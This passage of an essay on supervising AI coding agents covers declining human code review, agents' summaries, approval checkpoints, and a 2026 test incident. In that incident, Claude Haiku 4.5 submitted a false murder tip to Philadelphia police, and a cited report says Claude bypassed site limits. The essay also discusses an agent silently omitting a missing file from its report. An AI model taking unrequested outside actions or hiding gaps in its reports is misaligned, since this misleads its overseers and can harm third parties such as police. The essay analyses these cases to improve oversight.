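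The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these figures imply roughly the following numbers:

| Human review | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
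| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. That looks more like overload than complacency, and Moray and Inagaki would object to blaming the reviewers. Some reviewers may also have read the changes carefully and approved them without comment because they found nothing wrong.

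Reviewers also scrutinised AI-written code. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

Although review was lighter, the share of pull requests that undid previously merged changes fell slightly across the company. Individual developers' share of these reversions also did not rise after they started using AI.

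One possible reason is that supervision remained sound but moved to software. Automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, and may have caught many of the faults that people no longer looked for. The AI's code may also have been good enough to need less review.

But reversion is a weak test of either explanation. Someone has to notice a fault in a change before developers can revert it, and reviewers who read less code are less likely to notice. Developers who find a fault months later may repair it instead, because other code now depends on the change. A security weakness may do no visible harm until someone exploits it. Rapid growth in output also lowers reversions as a share of each month's changes, because reversions come later than the changes they undo. If developers revert 1% of changes a month after merging them, and monthly output grows from 1,000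 changes to 1,300, they will make 10 reversions in the second month, or about 0.8% of that month's changes.

He et al. estimate that the number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones. But in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

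He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. Their evidence supports this, but it does not establish that people were supervising the AI well. A better test would be to pick several hundred merged changes at random and have experienced programmers examine them thoroughly, without telling them which changes people had already reviewed.

The study found that starting to use AI raised managers' output by about 86%, a larger increase than for any group of engineers. He and colleagues think AI is letting managers who had written little code contribute more. Some of the people submitting AI-written code may therefore have had little recent practice at writing code themselves, though the study did not test programmers' skills.

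### What the agent reports back

A programmer who did not watch an agent work depends heavily on its summary. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to add up a company's sales for the year, but the file for March is missing. If the agent adds up the other eleven months and returns the total, the result will look complete. This hides the gap from the programmer, just as the autopilot hid the failing engine by silently compensating for it. If the agent said that the total leaves out March, the programmer could quickly correct the problem.

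Product design partly determines what an agent reports. A company could instruct its agent to list every gap of this kind, but the instruction will not help if the agent no longer has the information. When a long session exceeds the amount of text a model can work with at once, the software may summarise the earlier part. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it explained that each summary can leave out details about why a fix failed. It therefore gave the model a way to keep notes during long programming sessions. The programmer needs those details too, because a failed fix may reveal that the original diagnosis was wrong.

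A complete account can also be too long to be useful. If an agent lists 300 commands in the order it ran them, few people will notice a missing file mentioned on line 214. The account would be more useful with unmet requests, failed tests and guesses at the top and the full record below. Software could compile part of that list directly from the record of commands and test results, so that part would not depend on what the model reports.

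### The false tip in Philadelphia

A good summary helps only if someone reads it. On 18 July 2026, during a test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case.

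*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after its model submitted it. According to Fortune, Anthropic messaged the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police had not known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

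A search for errors might have missed this one, because a form that goes through may look like a completed task. The recipient's spam filter prevented harm, but it also meant that no detective called to ask about the tip, which could have revealed the error. The case does not show how long an ordinary user would take to notice it, because this was a test rather than a job that someone had requested and was waiting for.

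Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the cases the company has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent similar accidents in those tests, but many users need their agents to work on the web.

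### Changing what people see and approve

Designers can ask people to approve a plan before the agent starts, instead of approving each command. In the tax example, the plan might be to change how the shop calculates the total but leave past orders alone. A programmer can judge this more easily than a string of separate commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions, which suggests that they think harder about plans. They may also reject plans because they want something different, so the figures do not show that they catch more mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues asked people questions about an AI's plans, but their trial did not settle whether such questions help. People also cannot tell from a plan what went wrong after they approved it.

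A summary of deviations would fill that gap by listing where the agent departed from the plan, such as a step it skipped or a file it changed unexpectedly. The air traffic control study indirectly supports this, because people who could see the aircraft's altitudes coped better with the software's bad advice. But the display in that study always showed the information they needed, whereas an agent might omit the most important deviation from its summary.

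Checkpoints based on risk let routine actions go ahead and stop the agent before serious ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if an agent took 1,000 actions and stopped only before irreversible ones, its user would have about eight decisions to make. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and some reversible actions do serious damage before anyone reverses them.

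Anthropic's automatic check is a version of this idea in which software makes most of the decisions. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is favourable but limited, because users chose which method to use, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

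None of this shows that people examine requests more carefully when they receive eight instead of 1,000. The testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that fewer requests will not be enough, and that each one may also need an explanation of what could go wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. They would then make the hardest decisions with less practice at easier ones, much as Bainbridge expected.

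Companies can apply the same approach to finished code. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for how thorough reviews should be, and tracking which code people no longer read. A company might let software approve a spelling correction but require a person to review any change to payment processing. The study did not test these recommendations.

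To protect skill, an agent could also have a learning mode, in which it explains its approach and leaves some of the code for the programmer to write. The tutor that gave hints in the Turkish mathematics trial is a partial precedent, but its users were school students. Researchers could test the idea directly by giving some programmers a learning mode and others the ordinary agent for several months, then asking all of them to find faults in unfamiliar code without AI.
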